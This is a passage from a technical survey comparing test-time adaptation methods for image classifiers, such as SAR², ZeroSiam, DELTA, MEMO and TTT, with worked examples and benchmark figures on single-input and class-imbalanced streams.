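The inequity penalty distinguishes confident predictions from a shared bias toward one class. Suppose the logits are (5, 0, 0) for a dog, (0, 5, 0) for a cat and (0, 0, 5) for a fox. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.08. Because the last layer is linear, averaging the three feature vectors also averages their logits. The averaged logits are equal, so the inequity is zero. If all three feature vectors gave (5, 0, 0), the individual entropies would still be 0.08, but the inequity would be 1.02. With β = 50, this adds about 51 to the loss.

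The bank can also hide a collapse. If the model starts labeling every photo a dog, only the dog vector changes, and the old cat and fox vectors can keep the average balanced. The penalty therefore has to take effect while the model still gives some photos other labels.

With single inputs, SAR² raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from SAR's 34.5% to 53.8% on the group-norm ResNet and from 56.3% to 67.4% on the vision transformer. It beat the frozen model on all 15 corruptions with both networks. On the ResNet, it reached 63.4% on fog and 37.4% on defocus blur, where SAR had done worse than no adaptation.

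Part of the improvement may come from higher learning rates. For batches of 64, SAR² used four times SAR's learning rate on the ResNet and five times on the transformer. The penalties may make these larger steps safe, but the comparison with SAR does not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the learning rates.

SAR² applies its penalties even to images that the entropy filter rejects, so it makes two forward and two backward passes for every image. It took 226 seconds to process 50,000 images, about twice as long as SAR. A version that skips the penalties on rejected images took 163 seconds and was 0.4 points less accurate on mixed corruptions.

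### ZeroSiam: two predictions from one photo

Chen and colleagues developed ZeroSiam from an idea in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images by matching two versions of each one. Such a network could produce the same output for everything and match perfectly. Earlier methods prevented this by treating the two sides differently, and ZeroSiam does the same with two predictions from a single photo:

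1. The network computes the photo's features z once.
2. The target branch passes z straight to the last layer g, which gives the prediction pʳ = softmax(g(z)). The user sees this prediction.
3. The online branch first passes z through a small linear layer h, called the predictor, which gives pᵒ = softmax(g(h(z))).
4. ZeroSiam updates the predictor and the network's affine parameters to reduce the loss L = H(pᵒ) + αD(pᵒ, sg[pʳ]).

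D measures the disagreement between the two predictions by adding the KL divergences in both directions. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes pʳ a fixed target in the gradient computation. Chen and colleagues set α to 1.

The predictor starts as the identity, which leaves z unchanged. The two predictions are therefore equal at first, and the gradient for the affine parameters is the same as Tent's. As the predictor changes, the branches separate and the disagreement term starts to matter. The table shows its effect for the earlier dog photo:

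| Target prediction | Online prediction | Entropy | Disagreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

While the target stays at 0.7, the online branch can lower the loss by becoming somewhat more confident, but not by becoming almost certain. At the confidence that minimizes the loss, the gradient with respect to the online logits is zero, so the rest of the network receives no gradient from that photo.

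A simple predictor can protect the network because a linear layer can easily learn a pattern such as "make every photo look more like a dog". Once it has, the disagreement term opposes further movement in that direction, and less of the push reaches the affine parameters. Chen and colleagues found that the predictor moved further from the identity on streams with more uneven class proportions, where the push towards a few classes is stronger.

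Their ablations support this account. On class-ordered streams with the vision transformer, Tent was 47.3% accurate. A fixed random predictor raised this to 60.7% and a learned one to 64.1%. A deeper predictor did no better. Removing the stop-gradient lowered accuracy to 38.5%, because the target branch could then drift with the online branch.

### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues support ZeroSiam with a theorem that makes these assumptions:

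- A change in the weights alters the network's features by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The loss is smooth, and the learning rates are small enough for each step to lower it.
- Both branches start in a region where every class has a probability of at least δ, for some δ above zero.

According to the theorem, if the disagreement term is left out, each step changes the online branch's entropy more than the target's, and the entropy surface has its most negative curvature in the direction of collapse. By the same theorem, if the term is included, the two predictions converge and the online entropy stays above a positive minimum.

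This guarantee is limited because the proof of the minimum assumes that the target branch stays in the region where no class probability falls below δ. The target branch makes the predictions the user sees, so the proof assumes that the collapse that matters in practice does not happen.

The minimum is also positive only if

α > H(initial prediction) / −ln(1 − (K − 1)δ)

The right-hand side is never below 1. For the dog photo, with δ = 0.1, it is 0.80/0.22 = 3.6. The main experiments use α = 1, so the bound does not apply to them.

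The proof also relies on the inequality H(pᵒ) ≥ H(pʳ) − D, which does not hold in general. The second row of the table above is a counterexample, since the left side is 0.39 and the right side is 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51. The case for ZeroSiam therefore rests on its mechanism and experimental results.

### ZeroSiam on single inputs

Chen and colleagues tested five networks on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one image per update. The three new networks are ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network with layer normalization, and two small transformers.

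| Network | Frozen (%) | SAR (%) | DeYO (%) | ZeroSiam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (group norm) | 30.6 | 34.5 | 44.4 | 51.8 |
| ViT-Base | 29.9 | 56.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| ViT-Small | 22.9 | – | 43.3 | 51.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 34.6 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Swin-Tiny | 31.3 | 30.7 | 36.6 | 49.8 |

The table omits SAR's result on ViT-Small because the published figures duplicate Swin-Tiny's frozen accuracies.

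ZeroSiam beat the frozen model in all 75 combinations of corruption and network. It did so again in all 75 when inputs arrived one at a time and in class order, with average accuracies between 48.1% and 62.3%. SAR's accuracy on ViT-Base fell to 39.3% in this combined test. The test is closer to a phone user's stream than tests that change only one condition, although each run still contained only one type of corruption.

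SAR² was more accurate than ZeroSiam on both networks for which the two papers report single-input results, by 2.0 points on the ResNet and 3.5 on ViT-Base. But ZeroSiam requires less computation. It processed 50,000 images in 193 seconds on ViT-Base, the same time as Tent, because the extra prediction uses only the small predictor and the last layer.

Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the networks adapted one at a time to only the images that the frozen model had misclassified. They then measured accuracy on the full dataset. ZeroSiam averaged 52.0% across the networks and groups of corruptions, compared with 29.0% for the frozen models and 33.8% for SAR. This is further evidence that wrong predictions can provide useful updates. But the ResNet ended below its frozen accuracy on frost, brightness and JPEG compression, falling from 69.3% to 60.2% on brightness.

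ZeroSiam still requires a learning rate for the predictor. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing it before deployment, without photos or labels, by adapting to random noise and selecting the rate that changes the entropy of the predictions least. On the ResNet, this gave a rate ten times that of the affine parameters, which was also the most accurate of the six settings they tried. This way of choosing the rate does not work for every network, since the predictions of some ConvNeXt models on noise stay at maximum entropy whatever the rate.

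### Whether collapse remains possible

A flat minimum can be a bad one, because a completely collapsed model is also in a flat region of the loss. In the earlier two-class example, a model that classifies dogs and cats correctly with 95% confidence has an average entropy of 0.20. Adding 10 to every dog logit makes it classify everything as a dog and lowers the average entropy to about 0.004. Shifting the dog logits by 0.05 in either direction barely changes either model's average entropy, so a sharpness-aware loss, like ordinary entropy, is lower for the collapsed model.

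SAR can therefore make collapse harder to reach, but collapsing can still lower the loss. On frost-corrupted images ordered by class, the vision transformer's accuracy was 22.1% with filtering and sharpness-aware steps, below the frozen model's 26.3%. Restoring the source weights during the stream raised accuracy to 48.3%.

The same weakness appears on longer streams. Niu and colleagues tested the group-norm ResNet on class-ordered images with one corruption after another and no external reset. SAR averaged 27.4% accuracy, below the frozen model's 30.6%, although it had reached 37.2% when the experimenters reset the model before each corruption. SAR² averaged 49.3% without those resets and 51.7% with them. Its penalties increase the loss when the class vectors collapse, which a flatness requirement cannot do, though outdated vectors in the bank could still keep the penalties low during a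 collapse.

On ViT-Base with shuffled images, ZeroSiam's average accuracy rose from 62.6% in the first pass through the test set to 65.7% in the fifth, while Tent's fell from 47.9% to 41.3%. Giving every image the same one-hot prediction in both branches still minimizes ZeroSiam's loss, because the entropy and the disagreement are then both zero. Asymmetry changes the path the model takes during adaptation but does not remove this solution, although Chen and colleagues argue that it rules out constant outputs as valid minima.

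Chen and colleagues tried to rescue collapsed models, and their results fit this interpretation. They ran Tent until the transformer collapsed, then switched to ZeroSiam. The model recovered only with a randomly initialized predictor, because an identity predictor makes the branches agree and leaves almost no gradient. Even then, it recovered on only four of the seven corruptions.

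## Class balance and mixed domains when inputs arrive singly

SAR² and ZeroSiam resist collapse without estimating how common each class is in the stream. Other methods estimate these frequencies to keep a few classes from dominating the updates. This is difficult with single inputs because one photo provides very little information about class proportions, and several of these methods work by comparing the inputs in a batch.

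### A common class or a biased model

An entropy step reinforces the model's own prediction, so the classes the model predicts most often receive most of the updates. *DELTA* (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023) measured how uneven the predictions become on the CIFAR-100 test set, which has 100 images of each class. On clean images, the frozen model predicted its most common class 46 more times than its least common one. Severe Gaussian noise widened this gap to 956. Normalizing with test statistics narrowed it to 122 and raised accuracy from 27.0% to 58.0%. Adding Tent raised accuracy further, to 62.2%, but widened the gap to 270. When the inputs of each class arrived close together, the gap under Tent was 469.

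In these tests the experimenters knew that the classes were balanced. A deployed model can estimate the balance only from its own predictions, which reflect both the contents of the stream and the model's errors. Suppose a phone user photographs equal numbers of dogs and cats, and the model recognises 90% of the dogs but mistakes 30% of the cats for dogs. It then predicts "dog" for 60% of the photos (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). A perfect model would also predict "dog" 60% of the time if 60% of the photos showed dogs. Only the first model should be adjusted to predict "dog" less often, but the share of "dog" predictions is the same in both cases, and taking more photos would not reveal which case applies.

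### Re-weighting rare classes

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is dynamic online re-weighting (DOT), which gives more weight to inputs from classes that the model has rarely predicted. It keeps a vector z of estimated class frequencies, starting at 1/K for each of the K classes. For every batch of B inputs:

1. The model predicts probabilities p for each input, and DOT takes the most probable class k.
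2. DOT gives the input a weight w = 1/(zₖ + ε), where ε is a small constant.
3. It rescales the weights so that they average 1: w̄ᵢ = B wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ.
4. The model takes a gradient step on the weighted losses.
5. DOT updates the frequencies with the batch's average prediction p̄: z ← λz + (1 − λ)p̄.

If z is 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for fox, a photo predicted as dog has a raw weight of 1.67 and one predicted as fox has a raw weight of 10. In a batch of these two photos, the rescaled weights are 0.29 and 1.71, so the fox photo counts six times as much as the dog photo.

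DOT does not force predictions to be uniform across classes, which would be wrong if most of the images were of dogs. Zhao and colleagues compared it with two penalties that do. On ImageNet-C, the stronger penalty reached 48.9% accuracy on shuffled images but only 27.7% on streams with clustered classes, while DOT reached 49.9% and 47.4%.

DELTA combines DOT with batch renormalization, which normalizes features with a moving average of test statistics but still computes gradients through the current batch's statistics. On strongly clustered ImageNet-C streams with batches of 64, DELTA raised Tent's accuracy from 12.1% to 40.3%. Most of the gain on clustered streams comes from batch renormalization. On clustered CIFAR-100-C, for example, Tent's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 51.1% with DOT alone and to 66.7% with batch renormalization alone. DOT matters more in networks that normalize within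 each input, where clustered classes do not distort the normalization statistics.

### Weights that cancel

With a single input, step 3 divides the weight by itself. The result is 1 whether the model has predicted a rare class or a common one, so DOT keeps updating z but z no longer affects anything. Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, pointed this out after finding that DOT's benefit disappeared between batches of two and batches of one. Their average accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity 5 were:

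| Network | Batch size | Tent (%) | DELTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (group norm) | 2 | 23.9 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-50 (group norm) | 1 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| ViT-Base | 2 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| ViT-Base | 1 | 50.9 | 50.9 |

Niu and colleagues measured 30.6% for the frozen group-norm ResNet. Without re-weighting, the adapted model therefore does worse than the frozen one. Re-weighting makes it better than the frozen one, but only if at least two inputs arrive together.

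Mounsaveng and colleagues restore the effect by storing the weights of recent inputs and rescaling each new weight as though its input belonged to a batch of N. If a predicted fox follows a predicted dog and N is 2, the fox again has a weight of 1.71. The device stores a few numbers and no photos. On the group-norm ResNet, a buffer of two raised single-input accuracy to 38.9%. In their tests of combined techniques, they report the same figure for re-weighting plus an entropy filter, so the filter may account for some of the gain.

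Longer buffers did worse, with 38.3% for four weights, 36.2% for eight and 34.1% for 16. On the vision transformer, a buffer of 16 lowered accuracy to 42.1%, below Tent's 50.9%. Mounsaveng and colleagues suspect that longer buffers make the weights too noisy. Step size could also contribute, because a rescaled weight can be as large as the number of weights in the buffer. With a buffer of 16, one photo of an apparently rare class can move the model up to 16 times as far as usual.

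Zhao and colleagues instead avoid the cancellation by classifying each input immediately, storing it, and updating the model only after collecting a group. On CIFAR-100-C, this gave 69.1% accuracy for inputs arriving singly, compared with 69.8% for batches of 128. This works well where the device is allowed to keep photos, but the updates no longer come from single inputs.

### How many inputs a class frequency needs

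Even with the weights repaired, z is a poor estimate. Zhao and colleagues set the smoothing λ to 0.95 for ImageNet-C, so z mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − λ) = 20 or so updates. Those updates cover about 1,280 inputs in batches of 64 but only about 20 when inputs arrive singly, which leaves at least 980 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes out of the recent stream.

If a class makes up a share π of the stream, its observed share among n independent inputs has a typical relative error of

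√((1 − π)/(nπ))

If a class makes up one input in 1,000, estimating its frequency with a typical error of 10% of that frequency requires about 100,000 inputs. ImageNet-C has only 50,000 images per corruption. A moving average with smoothing λ is as noisy as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) inputs, which is 39 when λ is 0.95. Its typical error for this class is then about five times the frequency itself.

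Raising λ reduces the noise but makes the estimate slower to follow a change in the stream:

| Smoothing λ | Approximate memory (inputs) | Typical error for a 1-in-1,000 class | Adjustment to new proportions after 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 506% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.99998 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.2% |

With the longest memory, 100 photos from a dog show would barely change the estimate z. With the shortest, z shifts toward the dog classes almost immediately, but its values for classes that are only temporarily absent also shrink quickly. If a class starts at 1/1,000 and receives no probability for 100 inputs, its estimate falls to 0.6% of that value and its raw weight grows about 169-fold. Dropping the rescaling in step 3 would therefore give the weights an effect, but they would occasionally be enormous.

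These figures treat each prediction as a single label. DOT averages probabilities, which are less noisy, but clustered classes add noise because neighbouring inputs are not independent. A long memory reduces the noise, but the average still estimates how often the model predicts "dog", which may differ from how often dogs appear.

Even a rough estimate of each class's share of predictions can detect a collapse in progress. If "dog" makes up half of the predictions, 39 inputs are enough to estimate its share to within about 16%. EATA's redundancy filter uses a similar moving average and was enough to keep REALM from collapsing on severe noise. The filter needs a suitable cosine limit, though. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with batches, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.4 lowered accuracy on clustered ImageNet-C from 45.1% to 37.5%, but raised it on shuffled CIFAR-100-C from 67.5% to 69.7%.

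### Memories balanced by class

Instead of weighting a skewed stream, a method can store a small, balanced set of inputs and adapt on that. NOTE (2022) and RoTTA (2023) both do this, using predicted classes in place of true ones. Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026), in *GoTTA be Diverse*, separated the storage rules from the rest of each method so that they could compare the rules directly:

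- Reservoir sampling keeps a uniformly random subset of everything seen so far, so it reproduces any imbalance in the stream.
- NOTE's rule applies reservoir sampling within each predicted class, which stops a frequent class from filling the memory.
- RoTTA's rule also balances the predicted classes, and it discards old and uncertain inputs first.

None of these rules prevents the memory from holding several nearly identical photos of one dog. GoTTA's main rule compares a new input with the stored inputs of the same predicted class and rejects it if its class probabilities are almost the same as theirs. When a class has used up its slots, the new input competes with its nearest stored neighbour. A score based on age and entropy decides which one to keep:

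λₜ / (1 + e^(−a/N)) + λᵤ H / ln K

Here a is the time since the memory stored the input, N is the number of slots, H is the entropy of the prediction, and λₜ and λᵤ are weights. The memory discards the input with the higher score. Suppose both weights are 1 and the memory has 32 slots. A photo with a = 64 and a tenth of the maximum entropy scores 0.98, while a photo with a = 8 and half the maximum entropy scores 1.06. The memory discards the newer photo because its prediction is less certain.

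Alhuwaider and colleagues tested the rules on CIFAR-10-C with clustered classes and no reset between corruptions. The frozen network was 56.5% accurate, and RoTTA without a memory was about 50% accurate. With a memory, RoTTA's accuracy depended heavily on the number of slots:

| Storage rule | 8 slots (%) | 32 slots (%) | 64 slots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 17.5 | 40.3 | 57.7 |
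| NOTE's rule | 37.7 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| RoTTA's rule | 32.6 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| GoTTA's main rule | 34.9 | 73.9 | 75.5 |

With eight memory slots, RoTTA did worse than with no memory under every rule, which is unsurprising because the test had ten classes. Avoiding duplicates helped most at 32 slots and made little difference at 64.

These gains may come from better normalization statistics rather than better weight updates. With GoTTA's memory rule and 32 slots, re-estimating the statistics from the memory without training any weights gave 76.1% accuracy, more than RoTTA's 73.9%. Tent, which minimizes entropy, stayed between 12% and 16% with every memory rule at that size. A balanced memory can therefore correct batch-norm statistics without making entropy minimization safe.

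On ImageNet-C, Alhuwaider and colleagues gave RoTTA 64 slots for 1,000 classes. On moderately clustered streams, RoTTA's own rule and GoTTA's second rule, which removes the most redundant input of a class, both reached 38.7%, and GoTTA's main rule reached 37.8%. The first two probably tied because so few classes had even one stored input that a rule against duplicates within a class had little to remove. OriTTA, a method for long streams, instead stores one input for every class.

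These memories let a device classify each photo as it arrives and still update on many. But the device must keep the photos and process them again, and Alhuwaider and colleagues used streams that arrived in batches. Balancing can also reduce accuracy when the stream is already balanced. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) compared NOTE with Tent on CIFAR-10-C. On balanced data, NOTE was 81.8% accurate and Tent 86.3%. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, NOTE was 79.8% accurate and Tent 70.4%, slightly below the frozen model's 71.4%. On OfficeHome, a set of household objects in several visual styles, NOTE was 53.7% accurate, seven points below the frozen model.

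### Correcting outputs instead of weights

LAME, a 2022 method, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its predictions. It encourages inputs with similar features to have similar probabilities, while keeping each prediction close to the original. If pᵢ is the original prediction for input i and qᵢ the adjusted one, LAME minimizes

Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ qᵢ · qⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is large for inputs with similar features. Suppose a photo has probabilities of 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cat, and two neighbours with w = 1 each have 0.9 for dog. Holding the neighbours fixed, the best adjustment raises the photo's dog probability to 0.77.

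LAME works when neighbours usually share a class, as they do in a burst of photos of one dog. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with batches, it raised accuracy on strongly clustered CIFAR-100-C from 53.5% to 65.4%, but lowered it to 50.8% on shuffled images. LAME's updates don't persist, so they cannot cause a lasting collapse, but it still doesn't match the frozen model on every stream. A lone input has no neighbours, so only the KL term remains. Its minimum is qᵢ = pᵢ, so LAME returns the frozen model's prediction.

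Jang and Chung's method, DART, learns its corrections before deployment. They found that when a batch-norm network re-estimates its statistics from an unbalanced batch, it confuses particular pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, in much the same way under different corruptions. They also prove in a simple case that re-estimating the statistics can cause errors when class proportions change. DART therefore trains a small module on labelled source images, in batches with many different class proportions. The module takes a batch's average prediction and the average distance of its predictions from uniform. It outputs a matrix W and a vector b that turn each image's logits f into fW + b.

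The distance from uniform is needed because the average prediction alone can hide a severe imbalance. As Jang and Chung made their batches more unbalanced, the average prediction first moved away from uniform, then back towards it because the individual predictions had become less confident.

On the CIFAR-10-C stream with a 100-to-1 imbalance, DART raised accuracy with re-estimated statistics from 67.0% to 85.1% and left accuracy on balanced data unchanged at 85.2%. It was much less successful with 1,000 classes. On the ImageNet-C stream most strongly ordered by class, a version of DART for large benchmarks raised accuracy from 3.4% to 8.2%, still below the frozen model's 18.1%.

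With a single input, DART's average prediction is just the prediction for that input. A photo confidently classified as a dog gives DART the same summaries as a whole batch of dogs, so it would treat an ordinary photo as an extreme change in class proportions. DART is also trained to correct errors caused by batch normalization's shared statistics, which networks with group or layer normalization don't use.

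### Shrinking the estimate from a small batch

*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) gives unreliable estimates less influence when adapting vision–language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. Kang and Guo found that corruption makes the features of different images more alike, which biases predictions towards a few classes, and that entropy minimization amplifies this bias.

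CAMA balances confidence in individual predictions against the class proportions of the batch. Its loss is equivalent to

(1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + λ KL(p̄ ‖ π)

where p̄ is the batch's average prediction and π is a reference estimate of the stream's class proportions. (Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not a smoothing factor.) Kang and Guo estimate π before adaptation from the order in which the model ranks the classes, giving 1 to the top class, 1/2 to the next, 1/3 to the third and so on. Corruption can greatly inflate the probability of a favoured class, but that class can rank no higher than first. They then average these scores over the early inputs and move the resulting proportions closer together.

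Using ranks made a large difference. On ImageNet-C, CAMA was 34.93% accurate with this reference, 34.95% with the true class proportions and 23.41% with the model's average prediction. CLIP without adaptation was 24.5% accurate and Tent 25.2%.

A small batch gives a noisy p̄, so CAMA reduces the weight of the penalty according to the batch size:

λ = 1 + (λ₀ − 1) · B/(B + K − 1)

The starting value λ₀ balances the gradients of the two terms. With 1,000 classes, the factor on the right is 0.06 for a batch of 64, 0.004 for a batch of four and 0.001 for a single input. Shrinking the factor this way improved ImageNet-C accuracy by 2.7 points with batches of 64 and 11.2 points with batches of four, the smallest size in that test.

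For a single input, however, shrinkage leaves almost nothing to learn from. The average prediction p̄ is then the input's own prediction p, and the loss becomes

(1 − λ)H(p) − λ Σₖ pₖ ln πₖ

If λ₀ is 2, λ is 1.001 and the entropy terms nearly cancel. The remaining term depends on the reference π and not on what the photo shows. Kang and Guo prove that, when all the predictions in a batch are identical and λ is above 1, the best solution gives every class a positive probability. A batch of one has only one prediction, so it always meets the first condition, but its best solution is the same set of probabilities for every photo. On ImageNet-C the reference is nearly uniform, so the remaining term would have little effect and CAMA would probably do almost nothing.

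The calibration would also be slow. CAMA estimates π from at least as many inputs as there are classes, so with 1,000 classes a phone user would take at least 1,000 photos before the first update. For streams with strongly clustered classes, Kang and Guo add a small memory of past inputs, which would provide a real batch for computing the loss.

### Streams that mix domains

The phone user's weather and lighting can vary as much as the subjects. If the user alternates between a rainy street and a dim room, the same affine parameters receive some updates suited to rain and others suited to dim light. In Niu and colleagues' 2023 test of mixed corruptions, Tent lowered the vision transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to 16.5%.

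Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, ran Tent on each ImageNet-C corruption separately and compared the directions in which the weights moved. The cosine similarity between two corruptions averaged 0.69, but for one corruption it was close to zero with some of the others.

If the steps for the 15 corruptions are equally long and the model takes their average, it moves, on average, (1 + 14 × 0.69)/15 = 71% as far in the direction that suits a given corruption as it would if it adapted to that corruption alone. For a corruption whose direction was orthogonal to the other 14, the figure would be only 1/15, or 7%. Feeding the images singly does not remove the conflict, because with small learning rates the separate steps add up to nearly the same movement.

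MoETTA gives the model several sets of affine parameters. Most of the transformer's normalization layers keep their source values of γ and β and add a correction from one of several "experts", which are sets of offsets that start at zero. A small linear layer, the router, scores the experts using the average of the image's token vectors, and the normalization layer uses the highest-scoring one. The entropy step changes only that expert and the router, so rainy and dim photos can train different offsets without condition labels.

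Fan and colleagues compared the methods on mixed streams with batches of 64. The broader mixture in the table adds artistic renditions, drawings and difficult natural photographs to the corruptions.

| Method | ViT-Base, 15 corruptions (%) | ViT-Base, broader mixture (%) | ConvNeXt-Base, 15 corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 55.5 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| Tent | 63.2 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| SAR | 60.8 | 58.7 | 61.7 |
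| DeYO | 64.0 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| EATA | 64.3 | 62.0 | 64.5 |
| MoETTA | 67.2 | 65.1 | 67.4 |

Tent improved the transformer's accuracy here, although it had greatly reduced one's accuracy in the 2023 test. The architecture and type of stream are the same, but this transformer's trained weights make it nearly twice as accurate before adaptation. Mixed corruptions therefore do not always cause Tent to fail, and a stronger source model may be as useful as a more elaborate method. The table gives averages over whole mixtures, so a method could still have lowered accuracy on some corruptions.

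MoETTA took 2.5 times as long as the frozen model, compared with 2.3 times for Tent. In its ablations, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 28.7% when every image in a batch had to use the same expert rather than one chosen for that image, and to 22.4% when the experts were removed. These comparisons probably exaggerate the contribution of each part. The version without experts scored far below Tent's 63.2%, so the settings that suit the full method evidently do not suit the reduced versions.

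Single inputs would also disrupt the penalty that MoETTA uses to keep all its experts in use. Accuracy fell to 26.3% without this penalty. It equals N Σᵢ FᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, Fᵢ is the fraction of the batch that uses expert i, and Pᵢ is the router's average probability for that expert. With one input, Fᵢ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest, so the penalty is N times the router's probability for the chosen expert. It therefore discourages every choice equally, even the choice of an expert the model has hardly used.

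A running count of expert use could replace the batch fractions, and expert use would be much easier to estimate than class frequencies. Fan and colleagues obtained their best results with nine experts. If the model used them equally, measuring one expert's share to within 10% would take about 800 independent inputs, compared with about 100,000 to measure the frequency of a class that appears once in 1,000 inputs.

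## Discarding updates after each input, and hostile inputs when updates persist

A model that restores its source weights after every prediction doesn't need to estimate class frequencies, and its update on a rainy photo cannot conflict with its update on a dim one. Errors cannot accumulate, so the model cannot gradually collapse over a stream. When the rain stops, the model still starts from its source weights.

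The reset also discards all useful adaptation. After a thousand photos in the rain, the model is no better adapted to rain than it was at the start. This matters little for a user who takes only five photos, because small persistent updates would barely have helped by then. Across 50,000 images, the missed improvement is much larger.

When the classifier is reset after each photo, an update helps only if it improves the prediction for that photo. Minimizing the prediction's entropy does this poorly because it reinforces the class that already leads. If the update changes only the last layer, the leading class cannot change, because its logit rises the most. Methods that reset after each input therefore need another source of information. Khurana and colleagues' AugBN uses the photo's normalization statistics, while other methods use altered copies of the photo or an extra task.

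### MEMO: adapting to copies of one photo

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapt a classifier to many altered copies of a single image:

1. MEMO makes B copies of the photo, usually 64, with random alterations chosen to differ from the corruptions in the benchmarks.
2. The model classifies every copy, and MEMO averages the probabilities: p̄ = (1/B) Σᵢ pᵢ.
3. MEMO takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy H(p̄), changing all the network's weights.
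4. The updated model classifies the original photo, and MEMO restores the source weights.

The entropy of the average has two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/B) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The left-hand term is the average uncertainty of the predictions for each copy, and the right-hand term measures how much those predictions disagree. Suppose the model predicts dog with probability 0.9 and cat with 0.1 for one copy, and the reverse for another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, but their average, 0.5 for each animal, has an entropy of 0.693. The difference of 0.368 comes from the disagreement. MEMO can therefore change a wrong prediction if the model predicts the right class for most of the altered copies.

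The disagreement part contributed little. MEMO lowered the error of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10-C from 22.5% to 19.6%, and when Zhang and colleagues minimized only the average uncertainty, it fell to 20.0%.

MEMO depends on resetting the model after each input. In preliminary experiments without the reset, the model tended to give every input the same label with maximal confidence, as Seto and colleagues also found.

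### Whether the weights need to change

A classifier could average its predictions for the copies and report the most probable class without updating. Zhang and colleagues compared this with MEMO on a ResNet-50 and on RVT, a vision transformer designed for robustness. They also tested sample-count mixing of normalization statistics on its own. MEMO includes this mixing by default in networks with batch normalization.

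| Network and method | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, frozen | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50, average over copies | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 |
| ResNet-50, mixed statistics | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 |
| ResNet-50, MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| RVT, frozen | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| RVT, average over copies | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| RVT, mixed statistics | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
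| RVT, MEMO | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |

The ImageNet-C column gives the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides the error on each type of corruption by a reference network's error. Lower is better in every column.

On ImageNet-C, MEMO improved both networks, while averaging without an update made them worse. The mixed statistics alone accounted for 5.3 points of the ResNet's 6.8-point gain, but only 1.4 points of the transformer's 8.8-point gain. On ImageNet-A, averaging beat MEMO on both networks.

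Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a 2022 method, adapts vision–language models such as CLIP to one photo at a time. In the text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", it treats the words before the class name as adjustable vectors. It makes many random crops of the photo and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of the average prediction over those crops, classifies the photo, and restores the original prompt.

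ZERO, a 2024 method, showed that much of this gain doesn't require an update. Like TPT, it keeps only the confident crops, but it then takes a vote over their most probable classes. This worked about as well as TPT or better, and was much faster. A step that lowers the entropy of the average prediction mostly strengthens the class that already ranks first, and a vote can find that class without changing the prompt.

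The failure of plain averaging on ImageNet-C is consistent with this result. Plain averaging includes every altered copy, even those the model can hardly recognise, while ZERO discards copies with uncertain predictions. MEMO also classifies the original photo, which is usually easier to recognise than its copies.

### Test-time training with a rotation task

Test-time training (TTT), a 2020 method, uses rotation prediction instead of entropy. Its network splits into two branches after a shared set of layers. One branch classifies the image, and the other predicts whether it has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both branches are trained on the source data.

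When a photo arrives, TTT rotates it and takes a gradient step to improve the rotation predictions. The step changes the shared layers, so the classification branch, which stays fixed, receives new features. The rotation label is correct because TTT applied the rotation, so the step doesn't reinforce a guess about the class. The step helps only if features that are better for recognising rotation are also better for classifying the photo.

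TTT can restore the source weights after each image or keep the changes. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, note that keeping them works much better. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, TTT updated on one image at a time and kept the changes, which raised the group-norm ResNet-50's accuracy on severe Gaussian noise from 18.0% to 40.9%. MEMO reached only 18.5%, and Tent did much worse than the frozen model. On the vision transformer, TTT's accuracy varied widely with the order of the images.

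TTT's main disadvantage is that it requires the source data and a change to training. Niu and colleagues added a rotation branch to a finished network but still had to train the branch on ImageNet for 10 epochs. TTT also gained less than MEMO on CIFAR-10-C, lowering the error of its specially trained network from 22.8% to 21.5%.

### Accuracy and running time

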